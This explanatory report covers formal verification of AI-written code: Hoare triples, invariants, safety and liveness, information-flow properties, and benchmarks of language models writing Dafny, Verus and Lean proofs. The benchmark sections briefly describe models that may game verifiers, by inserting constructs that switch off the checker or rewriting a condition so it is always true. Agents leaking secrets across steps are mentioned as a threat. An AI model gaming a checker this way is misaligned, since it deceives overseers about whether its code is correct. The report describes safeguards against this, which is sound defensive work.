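# Formal verification of critical software invariants as a safety measure for AI-written code

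## What a machine-checked proof about a program says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program has a stated property. An engineer writes the property in a formal language, as a specification. A person or a machine then constructs a proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems that researchers have built this way, and adds that industrial engineers rarely use the method, even for medical devices and aircraft. Interest has grown because AI systems now write much of the world's new software, and the validity of a proof does not depend on who wrote the code.

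Most figures on how much code AI writes come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines merged to production and excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus puts Claude's share at more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus does not define a contribution, and Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved all of it. Fortune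 (2026) reported lower shares elsewhere in January, with AI writing about 30% of code at Microsoft as of April 2025 and about 29% of Python functions written in the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub.

People cannot read code as fast as AI systems produce it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company as the company tried to double its output with AI. By the end, in April 2026, about 90% of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval to join the codebase) carried the company's AI label. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, so the study shows that review became thinner, but not that the software got worse.

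Reviewers report some decline in quality. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company, though fewer answered each question. Keeping up with review had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%, while 40% saw subtly incorrect code more often and 26% saw it less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but introduced a fault that affected how almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the change. The evidence from open-source AI projects is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the human review rates of AI-written and other pull requests, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor.

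### Tests, proofs and the Hoare triple

Newman's interviewees noted that subtly wrong changes can pass all their tests. A test checks whether the program gives the expected result for one chosen input, while a proof covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought to try.

The standard way to write such a claim is the Hoare triple, after the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who set out the logic behind it in 1969:

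{P} C {Q}

In a Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, C is a piece of code, P is the precondition, which must hold when the code starts, and Q is the postcondition, which must hold when it ends. The triple is true if every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P either ends in a state satisfying Q or never ends. It does not cover runs that start in any other state. Because a program that always loops forever satisfies any triple, many verifiers (programs that check whether code meets its specification) also require evidence that each loop ends, usually a quantity that shrinks with every round and cannot shrink indefinitely.

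A verifier proves triples using fixed rules for each kind of statement. For an assignment, whatever must be true of the variable afterwards must be true of the assigned expression beforehand. For example, for x ≤ 10 to hold after x := x + 1, x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before it. For two statements in a row, the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. The verifier applies such rules from the last line to the first, turning the whole function into a code-free logical formula called its verification condition. If the formula is true for all values of its variables, the triple holds.

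### A transfer between two accounts

Take a ledger that stores a balance for each account, in whole numbers. Its function transfer(a, b, amount) moves money from account a to account b. Two things must never go wrong: no balance may fall below zero, and the sum of all balances must stay the same. In notation close to that of the verifier Dafny, with "requires" for preconditions and "ensures" for postconditions, a first version looks like this:

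```
transfer(a, b, amount)
  requires every balance >= 0
  requires 0 <= amount <= bal[a]
  ensures  every balance >= 0
  ensures  total(bal) == old(total(bal))
{
  x := bal[a]
  y := bal[b]
  bal[a] := x - amount
  bal[b] := y + amount
}
```

The lower bound on the amount is easy to forget. Without it, a transfer of −200 from an account with 100 to an account with 50 would satisfy amount ≤ bal[a] and leave the receiver at −150.

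Ordinary tests pass. With 100 in one account and 50 in the other, a transfer of 30 leaves 70 and 80, so the total stays at 150. Transfers of 100 and 0 also work. But if a caller passes the first account as both source and destination for a transfer of 30, the function reads 100 into both x and y, writes 70, and then overwrites the 70 with 130. The total has risen by 30, and the account holder can repeat the transfer to raise it again.

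A tester who draws both accounts at random from a thousand would hit this case about once in a thousand runs, so patient random testing finds it. It would have little hope against a fault that needs one particular 64-bit amount. The verifier draws no samples. Its rules produce this condition for the second postcondition:

for all a, b and amount with 0 ≤ amount ≤ bal[a], the total after setting a to bal[a] − amount, and then b to bal[b] + amount, equals the total before.

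If a and b differ, the two changes cancel and the condition is true. If a and b are the same account, the later write overwrites the earlier one, the new total is the old total plus the amount, and the condition reduces to amount = 0. The precondition doesn't guarantee that, so the verifier reports that it could not prove the postcondition. A counterexample is a = b with a balance of 100 and an amount of 30. The postcondition on non-negative balances is proved in both cases, since 130 is not below zero. The faulty code would have passed if the specification had included only that postcondition, and whether a specification captures what people wanted is a separate problem.

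One repair is to add the precondition a ≠ b to the contract, so that the existing code meets its specification. The verifier then requires a proof that the two accounts differ wherever verified code calls transfer, so a web form that passes on whatever the user typed will need a check before the call. Callers outside the verified code can still pass the same account twice, in which case the proof doesn't guarantee the result.

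The other repair changes the code so that it reads the second balance after the first write:

```
  bal[a] := bal[a] - amount
  bal[b] := bal[b] + amount
```

Now the total falls by the amount and then rises by the same amount, whichever accounts are involved. If an account transfers 30 to itself, its balance goes from 100 to 70 and back to 100. No extra precondition is needed, so callers don't have to check whether a = b. Both repairs produce a valid proof, so people must still decide whether the design should forbid self-transfers or make them harmless.

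### Invariants

A triple about transfer covers a single call. A bank needs the ledger to be correct after millions of calls in an unpredictable order, and no test suite can cover every possible order. A proof can cover them all by using an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. The ledger's system invariant is that every balance is at least zero and that the balances add up to T, the sum originally paid in.

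The argument has two steps:

1. The invariant holds in the initial state. The opening balances are non-negative and add up to T.
2. Every operation preserves it. If the invariant and the operation's precondition hold before the operation, the invariant holds after it.

By induction, the property then holds after any number of operations in any order. For transfer, step 2 is the triple from the example, and every other function that can write to the balances needs the same kind of proof. One unproved maintenance function that edits balances directly would break the argument. An operation here means a complete call. The invariant holds between calls but may be false during one, as it is halfway through the repaired transfer, when 30 units are missing from the total. If another part of the program could read the ledger during a call, the author would have to prevent that with a lock or also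 prove something about the intermediate states.

An invariant can be true and still fail step 2. Suppose the ledger also stores standing orders, and a nightly function executes them through transfer. This function checks that the payer's balance covers the order, but it doesn't check for negative amounts, because another function refuses them when the customer sets up the order. The running system therefore never contains a negative order. The proof still fails, because in step 2 the verifier may assume only the invariant and the precondition, and neither rules out a stored order for −200. The author has to strengthen the invariant with the clause "every stored order has a non-negative amount" and prove that clause for all operations too. Much of the work of verification is finding such clauses.

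Loops need the same reasoning on a smaller scale. The Dafny project gives the example of a method that computes the integer square root of N, which is the number r with r² ≤ N < (r+1)². The code starts with r = 0 and adds 1 as long as (r+1)² ≤ N. For N = 10 it stops at 3, because 4² = 16 is too large. The code and specification are both correct, but Dafny cannot verify the method without the loop invariant r² ≤ N. A loop may run any number of times and Dafny does not unroll it, so the proof relies on an invariant for facts about the state after the loop. This invariant holds at the start because 0 ≤ N. Each iteration preserves it because the loop body runs only when (r+1)² ≤ N, and r+1 then becomes the new r. When the loop stops, its condition is false, so N < (r+1)². This and the invariant together give the postcondition.

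### Two families of tools

Dafny, like Verus (for Rust programs) and SPARK (for a subset of Ada), sends its verification conditions to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, an automatic logic engine. The solver searches for values that make the negation of a condition true. If it proves that there are none, the condition holds in all cases. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, like the self-transfer above. It may also run out of time without an answer, since no algorithm can settle every formula of this kind.

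The author must give such a verifier the program, its preconditions and postconditions, and hints wherever the solver gets stuck, such as loop invariants, intermediate assertions, and arguments that loops end. The number of hints depends on the code. The Dafny project took 326 programs from a public collection, removed all such hints, and ran the verifier again. Only 83 failed, so the solver needed no help with about three quarters of them. These were stand-alone files, so the result is weak evidence about large systems. The ledger would need at least one hint. Its total is a sum over a list of accounts of any length, so the author would probably have to state as a separate lemma that changing one balance by some number changes the total by the same number.

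A failed run is hard to interpret. The Dafny project lists three possible causes: the specification is wrong, the code is wrong, or both are right and an annotation is missing. The square-root method and the faulty transfer produce nearly the same error message, that a postcondition might not hold, so someone has to work out which cause applies.

The other family is proof assistants. The best known are Lean, Rocq (until recently Coq) and Isabelle, and the earliest was Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn began in 1967. The author writes the argument in a formal language, using commands such as "do an induction on the list of accounts", "split into the cases a = b and a ≠ b", "apply this lemma" and "simplify". The assistant expands these commands into elementary steps, and a small component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) accepts the proof only if each step follows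 from the rules of the logic. Proof assistants offer some automation, including calls to external solvers, but the author can in principle write any proof the logic can express, even one an automatic engine couldn't find. Proving a statement such as "this compiler never changes the meaning of a program" usually requires the author to supply the argument this way.

Writing such proofs has taken a lot of human labour. Kleppmann gives figures for seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved it correct in Isabelle. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of C. According to the Dafny project, the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Kleppmann concludes that for most systems the bugs were expected to cost less than the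 proofs that would have removed them.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

That labour goes into finding proofs. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists, so no search method is guaranteed to finish. But a finished proof is finite, and a program can check it by testing each step against a fixed list of rules.

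Because of this difference, nobody has to trust the author of a proof. Kleppmann argues that it does not matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A careless or hostile author can waste computing time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, provided that the checker is sound and the author cannot alter the specification. By contrast, Newman's interviewees used to decide how closely to review a change by what they knew about the person who had written it. Several found that this no longer worked when they could not tell how far that person had engaged with the AI's output.

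Because checking a proof takes little effort, it is also practical to have a machine search for one. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one of the compiler's transformations correct in Rocq. The model wrote a piece of proof, compiled it, read the error and tried again, sometimes for many hours unattended. The complete proof took about 96 hours and was some 7,800 lines long. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer wrote none of the proof code but had to explain the reasoning in plain language at a few points where the model was stuck. This is one person's account of one proof, and the model used an existing proof of a related transformation as a template.

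The asymmetry between finding a proof and checking it is weaker for SMT-backed verifiers. A Dafny file contains the author's hints rather than a full proof, so although whoever checks it still doesn't have to trust the author, they have to rerun the solver's search and trust the solver, which is a much larger program than a proof assistant's kernel.

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s for computers that have to run code from an untrusted source, for instance when an operating system loads an extension somebody else wrote. The receiver sets a safety policy in advance. The supplier has to find a proof that the code obeys the policy and send it with the code. The receiver then checks the proof against the code before running anything. If someone tampers with the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the check fails, or the altered code still obeys the policy.

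Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, applied this arrangement to language models. In their scheme, the company that runs the model is the well-resourced, untrusted supplier, and the programmer with a laptop is the receiver. Like Necula, they chose general safety properties over a full specification for each task, so a user or team selects a property once and applies it to all code the model delivers. All dangerous operations, such as opening or writing a file, must go through a fixed set of functions, each with preconditions that follow from the chosen property. The model must prove these preconditions at every call.

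In their case study, a single small task, GPT-4 had to append an externally supplied file name to a fixed directory's path. In plain Python, its code worked but accepted names such as "../../etc/passwd", which lead out of the directory. In Dafny, with the preconditions in place, its first attempt passed the verifier and cost about 11 cents. GPT-4 met the requirement as the ledger's first repair did, by giving its own function preconditions that exclude such names. Any verified code that calls the function must therefore first prove that the name is harmless.

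## Which properties are proved, and what each kind rules out

A proof excludes only the failures that its property covers, so a team has to decide early which failures it most wants to exclude. Properties range from "this program never divides by zero" to a complete description of what the program should do. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, ranks them by effort. It recommends proving the absence of run-time errors by default in critical software, proving key data invariants for a subset of the code, and proving full functional correctness only for the most critical parts.

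### From crash-free code to full correctness

The cheapest of these properties is that no operation ever runs on values for which it is undefined:

at every a[i]: 0 ≤ i < length(a), and at every x / y: y ≠ 0

The verifier derives such conditions from the code, so the author has little to specify. According to AdaCore, automatic provers typically settle 95% to 98% of them. The proof rules out buffer overflows, which attackers use to take control of C programs, and SPARK's restrictions on pointers prevent a program from using memory it has already released. The program can still run out of memory or compute a wrong result without crashing, like the faulty transfer that creates money when an account pays itself.

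A team can also attach a precondition to every function that could do damage, such as one that deletes files:

for every call f(x) of a dangerous function f: Pre_f(x) holds

If the precondition requires the path to lie inside one directory, the program cannot touch files elsewhere, but it can still delete the wrong file inside that directory.

Data invariants, such as the ledger's, cover the whole state of the system. With I′ for the invariant I after a step, the two parts of the proof are:

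Init ⇒ I, and I ∧ Step ⇒ I′

Proving that account balances never go negative and that transfers leave their total unchanged rules out data that violates either invariant, however long the system runs. The proof doesn't rule out a transfer that pays the wrong customer, because such a transfer can satisfy both invariants.

Access control concerns who may do what. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a definition that amounts to this:

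for every step i: rights needed for step i ⊆ rights the requester held just before it

Isolation applies the same idea to memory, requiring that no step of component A reads or changes component B's memory. Such a proof rules out a customer moving money out of someone else's account, but not the misuse of rights someone already has. For example, a program allowed to read balances and send mail can still mail the balances to a stranger.

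When an AI system rewrites existing code, for instance to make it faster, the old version can serve as the specification:

for every input x: new(x) = reference(x)

The rewrite then cannot change any result, but it also reproduces every bug in the reference, and it may be slower.

Full functional correctness requires a postcondition Q that covers everything the program should do:

for every x with P(x): the program ends, and Q(x, result) holds

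AdaCore notes that projects rarely reach this level, and then usually for small parts of an application. Binary search is well suited to it. In AdaCore's vendor demonstration, *How to Prove the Correctness of AI-Generated Code Using Formal Methods* (2026), the proof tool exposed a couple of faulty corner cases in an AI-written version. Even a full proof doesn't rule out mistakes in Q or cover anything Q omits, such as running time.

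### Preconditions the user doesn't have to write

Kamran and colleagues call their scheme for dangerous calls proof-carrying code completions, or PC3. The user picks the property from a plain-language list, for example that no path contains "..", and a generator turns it into the preconditions, so the user writes no logic. The model also receives five worked examples. If the verifier rejects the code, the error messages go back to the model, for up to five attempts.

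In the 2024 prototype, however, the generator did not yet exist, and the researchers wrote the preconditions by hand, including eleven for the function that joins paths. A generator would also have to be correct, because a valid proof of a precondition that is too weak doesn't guarantee the property the user chose.

The researchers also had to check that the code hadn't passed the verifier without doing anything useful. If a function's preconditions contradict each other, no call can satisfy them, and the verifier accepts any code in the body. They therefore added the assertion "false" to the body, which Dafny accepts only if no valid call can reach it. They also read the code and confirmed that it did what the task asked. This shows that the method can work, but one case is too few to estimate how often it does.

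The choice of property also matters. Kamran and colleagues give the example of a function, written by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, that read a user's private key instead of the public one. A ban on ".." in file paths would not have caught the error, because the path contained none. The prototype also offers a ban on opening sensitive files, which would catch it if it covered private keys.

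Later work has automated more of this. Yuan (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, used documentation to derive formal properties and rules for calling library functions, then checked the generated code against them. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, though the process still needed some effort from users.

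### Safety and liveness

In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced another way to classify these properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction exact. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has stopped repeats its last state forever.

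- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it.

"No balance is ever negative" is a safety property because any violation happens at a specific step, when a balance falls below zero. "The system eventually carries out every accepted payment order" is a liveness property because an order that has waited a year may still go through tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. Full correctness, for example, combines "the program never ends with a wrong result" with "the program ends".

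An invariant proof shows that no single step breaks the invariant. It cannot show that the system will ever carry out an order, because waiting another step never breaks the invariant. A liveness proof, which shows that the system eventually will, needs a quantity that shrinks, like the one used to prove that a loop ends. For a queued order, this can be the number of orders ahead of it, provided that new orders join at the back. The proof also needs a fairness assumption, such as that the system eventually runs the payment function whenever an order is waiting. If urgent orders can jump the queue, the number can rise again and the proof fails, correctly, because an ordinary order might then wait forever.

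*Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of verified protocols that let networked computers agree on a shared record, rates liveness proofs as significantly harder to mechanise than safety proofs. Liveness proofs depend more on assumptions about the network, and a typical theorem guarantees progress only once the network is working well. AI systems can also find liveness harder to prove. In one example from *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the invariants of an algorithm in which several processors share locks, but did not finish proving that every processor keeps making progress. The missing part included an argument that two loops end.

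### A ledger that does nothing

The ledger's invariant is a safety property, and an empty function preserves it:

```
transfer(a, b, amount)
  requires every balance >= 0
  requires 0 <= amount <= bal[a]
  ensures  every balance >= 0
  ensures  total(bal) == old(total(bal))
{
}
```

No balance changes, so both postconditions hold. Requiring the function to end doesn't help, since it ends at once. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines a safety property as one that a run satisfies exactly when every finite beginning of the run, followed by a halt, satisfies it. A system that has kept its safety properties so far can therefore halt at any moment without breaking them.

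To exclude the empty function, the author has to specify what a transfer achieves. For two different accounts, that means:

```
  ensures  bal[a] == old(bal[a]) - amount
  ensures  bal[b] == old(bal[b]) + amount
```

Another postcondition should require that all other accounts stay unchanged. Together with a proof that the function terminates, these postconditions guarantee that the money moves. They take more work to write than an invariant because each function needs its own, while one invariant covers every function that accesses the ledger.

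The invariant alone is enough for safety when inaction is harmless and people notice it. If the bank notices that payments have stopped, its staff can restore an older version of the code, with every balance intact. A transfer that moves no money is more dangerous if it reports success, because a seller may then ship goods without being paid.

An invariant is not enough when inaction causes the harm. For example, a brake controller that never brakes satisfies every rule against braking at the wrong time. The team can often add a deadline, which turns the requirement to act into a safety property. "The brakes engage within 200 milliseconds after the driver presses the pedal" is violated once that time passes without braking, even if the program has stopped. "The brakes engage eventually" is never violated at a particular moment, because the brakes could still engage later.

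### Secrets and pairs of runs

Access rules control each operation separately. As Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, an AI agent might read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, even if the rules permit both steps. A blunt remedy is a safety property that Clarkson and Schneider use as an example: the system never writes to the network after reading a file. That also blocks harmless messages. Non-interference is more precise, since it requires only that secrets have no effect on what outsiders observe. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives a simple version:

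for any two runs: same public inputs ⇒ same public outputs

Suppose the ledger refuses payments to any account that holds more than a million. A stranger who sends one unit and is refused learns something about the receiver's balance. This leak is visible only when that run is compared with another in which the stranger sends the same payment, but the balance is lower and the payment goes through. An ordinary invariant describes the states of a single run, so it cannot express the requirement.

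Self-composition avoids this problem. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes how the verifier combines two copies of the program, each with its own variables. The proof assumes that both copies receive the same public inputs and shows that their public outputs agree, which is an ordinary safety property of the combined program.

This simple version rejects programs that make random choices, because their outputs may differ even when no secret leaks. A more permissive version requires that, for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public behaviour of the second. Comparing a fixed number of copies of the program cannot prove that this third run exists.

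The permissive version also works poorly with refinement, a common method in which engineers prove that a simple abstract description allows everything the concrete program does. Refinement preserves ordinary safety and liveness properties, but not necessarily the permissive version. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement of this system, but it reveals the secret.

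According to *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025), the more common form of non-interference ignores leaks through a program's progress. A program that stops if a secret bit is 0 and loops forever if it is 1 can therefore satisfy this form even though it reveals the bit.

Odersky and colleagues use a type system instead of a proof about two runs. A type system is a set of rules that the compiler checks before the code runs. Their tool wraps classified data in a container, and an agent's code may process the contents only with functions that have no side effects, so the code cannot write the data to a file or send it anywhere. In their experiments, agents wrote code under these rules with no significant loss in task performance. The guarantee depends on the compiler, the tool's library and the runtime, which Odersky and colleagues treat as trusted.

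### Letting the model propose the properties

*Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) let the model choose the properties but used a weaker check. Given a task in plain language, GPT-5.1 listed properties the program should have, wrote the program in C and inserted the properties as assertions. Bounded model checkers then tested the assertions. They unroll each loop a fixed number of times, here at most five, and cover every input within that limit. Unlike Dafny, they need no loop invariants.

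The model produced 514 assertions across 17 tasks, from bubble sort to the simplex algorithm. The checkers confirmed 474 outright and another 5 on the assumption that earlier assertions held. Of the remaining 35, 14 came from a single task, and Wu and colleagues attribute those to the checker's approximations rather than to the program.

A confirmed assertion may still fail on longer runs. The bubble-sort task allows arrays of up to 100 numbers, but the checkers limit loops to five iterations, so they cover only arrays of about five numbers. The model also shrinks constants to keep loops within that limit, so the checkers run on a modified program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an assertion can hold for the modified program but fail for the one the user receives.

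Some assertions prove very little. In the published bubble-sort example, the model's assertion was meant to show that a counter equals the number of swaps, but it checks only that the program copied the counter into the output variable on the previous line.

To test whether the assertions help people, the researchers asked crowdworkers ten multiple-choice questions about the programs. Some saw the confirmed assertions as plain-language comments, and others did not. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight of the ten questions, and on one it rose from 40% to 100%. The Brief's *AI code generation that comes with formal correctness proofs* (2026) reports over 400 participants and 18 tasks, but the current version of the paper reports 400 completed tasks, and one person could answer several questions. Each question was about a fact stated in one of the comments. The study therefore shows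 that accurate comments help readers, but it cannot separate that benefit from any benefit of verification.

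## How a language model writes code together with its proof

Once a team has fixed a property, a language model can write a program, submit it to the verifier, read the errors and try again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word vericoding for the task in which a model receives a formal specification and must produce both the program and a proof that the program meets it. Their procedure has six steps:

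1. The researchers prepare a file that contains the specification, with holes where the code and the proof belong.
2. The model reads the file and returns a block of text for each hole. It may add helper functions and lemmas.
3. A script scans the blocks for constructs that would switch off the checker, such as an instruction to assume a false statement.
4. The script inserts the blocks into the file and runs the verifier.
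5. If the scan and the verifier both pass, the task is solved. Otherwise the model receives its failed file with the error messages, and the process returns to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the task counts as failed.

The specification lies outside the holes, so the model is not allowed to change it, but the model may change the program between rounds, for instance by replacing a clever algorithm with a simpler one that is easier to prove correct.

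The verifier's error messages help a good deal more than extra attempts alone. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the specification and the code for 200 competition problems and asked only for the proofs. The model solved 10.5% with one attempt and 20.5% with ten independent attempts. When it could read the verifier's errors and revise its last proof, it solved 48.5% within ten rounds. Weak models may not benefit, as GLM-4.7-Flash stayed at 2.5% however many rounds of repair it had.

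### A missing invariant

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate proof annotations with a short Dafny method that adds up the numbers from 0 to n. The method below is a variant that adds up the first m odd numbers, which always gives m². Suppose a model's first attempt has the right code but no loop invariants:

```
method OddSum(m: int) returns (sum: int)
  requires m >= 0
  ensures sum == m * m
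{
  sum := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < m
  {
    sum := sum + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, and for m = 4 it returns 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Dafny still reports that the postcondition might not hold, as it did for the square-root method. In the second attempt, the model adds a line below the loop condition:

```
    invariant sum == k * k
```

Each round preserves this invariant, because k² + 2k + 1 equals (k+1)². But the postcondition still fails. The loop stops when k < m is false, which tells the verifier only that k ≥ m. For all it knows, k could be m + 3 and the sum correspondingly too large. The third attempt supplies the bound:

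```
  while k < m
    invariant 0 <= k <= m
    invariant sum == k * k
```

Now k must equal m after the loop, so the second invariant becomes the postcondition. The executable lines stayed the same in all three attempts. A model that treated the first error as a bug in the code might have rewritten a correct loop.

Other loops need an invariant that is harder to guess from the postcondition. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that reverses the digits of a number. Its loop removes the last digit of one variable and appends it to another, so 123 passes through the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that continuing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same final answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant without seeing the existing proof and completed about 150 lines of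 Lean in roughly two minutes, with three submissions to the official check.

### Code and proof from a specification

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues took them from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them between the three languages. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. The function's postcondition requires the value of the result to equal the sum of the two input values.

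Nine models had five attempts at each task, or ten on a difficult group about arithmetic with very large numbers. These were the results in September 2025:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column gives the rates people usually quote, but it pools attempts by nine models, up to 45 per task, or 90 in the large-number group. The middle column is a better guide for a team that uses one model. Both columns count proofs of the specification as written, even though some specifications in the collection are weak.

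Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the languages but don't test them separately. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so a proof about a sum can ignore overflow. Verus checks real Rust code, in which a sum may not fit into 32 bits. It also separates the number types used in specifications from those used at run time, and automatic translation often confused the two. Verus is newer too, so models have trained on less of it. For Lean, models have trained mostly on proofs of mathematical theorems, few of which concern programs. A person writing Lean also sees what remains to be proved after each step, whereas the models in this experiment received that information only five times per task.

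The gap also appears when the tasks are the same, so translation alone cannot explain it. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the same classical algorithms in all three languages. With up to eight rounds of repair, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.86% in Dafny and 11.69% each in Verus and Lean. Models did reasonably well on sorting and basic data structures but struggled with graph algorithms and advanced data structures. The Dafny result is about half the pooled rate on the vericoding benchmark, which suggests that the mix of tasks matters as much as the language.

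Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark have solutions of under 100 lines. Success rates fell as the model's solution grew longer, but they were only weakly related to the length of the specification, which can be short even when the proof it requires is long.

The Lean figure is the most dated of the three. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested current models on 423 of the Lean specifications. In the original loop, and without extended reasoning, closed American models did about as well as their predecessors. Yao then ran the models as agents that could search mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, with up to 50 model calls per task. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks this way. The rise from 27% shows that the five-attempt loop had held the Lean scores down, but it doesn't measure progress between models, because the new figure comes from a subset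 of the specifications and allowed ten times as many model calls.

Yao also tried having one agent direct several others along different branches of a proof. This solved a wider range of moderately hard tasks with less computing, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest tasks.

### Only the annotations

In an easier task, the model is given the program and its specification and must add only the invariants and assertions that the verifier needs. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) tests this on 782 programs. The best model tested in June 2024, Claude 3 Opus, solved 68% of them. When Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%. They also report 96%, which counts every task that at least one of their models solved. The gain for a single model is therefore 21 percentage points, rather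 than the 28 that their abstract implies.

Changing how a model is used can improve results as much as switching to a better model. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) raised the score of the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 by 16 points, to 86%. The system rejects edits to the program's logic, deletes unnecessary invariants and retrieves general proof strategies from a prepared collection. Without that collection, the score falls to 76%.

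AxDafny, which Breen and colleagues published in June 2026, does without such a collection. It has three parts:

- A proposer, which is a language model, writes the complete Dafny file.
- A reviewer first checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still there and that the file contains no forbidden constructs. It then runs Dafny, which can supply counterexamples for some failures. Finally, a second language model looks for tricks that the fixed checks miss, such as rewriting a condition so that it is always true.
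- A memory keeps the last attempt in full, along with a running summary of lessons from all earlier ones, so the proposer doesn't repeat old mistakes.

The system gets up to 20 attempts per task. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved 725 of the 782 DafnyBench tasks (92.7%), compared with 68.5% for the same model in a single attempt. Most of the gain came in the first five attempts. Breen and colleagues report a 6.5-point lead over DafnyPro, which they treat as the best earlier system, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89%, and the lead over that result is about 3.5 points.

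AxDafny also solved 56.4% of 250 problems from programming competitions, a harder task in which it received the problem text and a formal specification and had to write both the program and the proof. It solved 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 alone solved 11.6%, but it had only one attempt at each problem, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reviewer and the memory improve on retrying alone.

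Breen and colleagues also converted the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original competition tests on them. Of the 127 programs, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications generally set no limit on running time, so a model can write a slow program that is easy to prove correct. Dafny's conversion to Python also slows the programs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

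### From a problem statement to a proof

Engineers usually start from a description in plain language, with no specification at all. VeriContest measures that situation with 1,006 problems from the competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces. For each one, Xie and colleagues prepared a Verus specification, a Rust program, a proof, and tests with correct and incorrect outputs. They could therefore score each part of the work separately as well as the whole. GPT-5.5 achieved the highest end-to-end score of ten models, with one attempt per task:

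| Task for GPT-5.5 | Solved |
|---|---|
| Description → code | 97.51% |
| Description → specification | 57.16% |
| Specification and code → proof | 13.82% |
| Description → specification, code and proof | 6.76% |

These figures come from a revised version of the benchmark. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) records an end-to-end rate of 5.51% on the LeetCode part of an earlier version. In the revised version, GPT-5.5 solved 10.0% of the easy LeetCode problems end to end, 4.6% of the medium ones and 1.6% of the hard ones.

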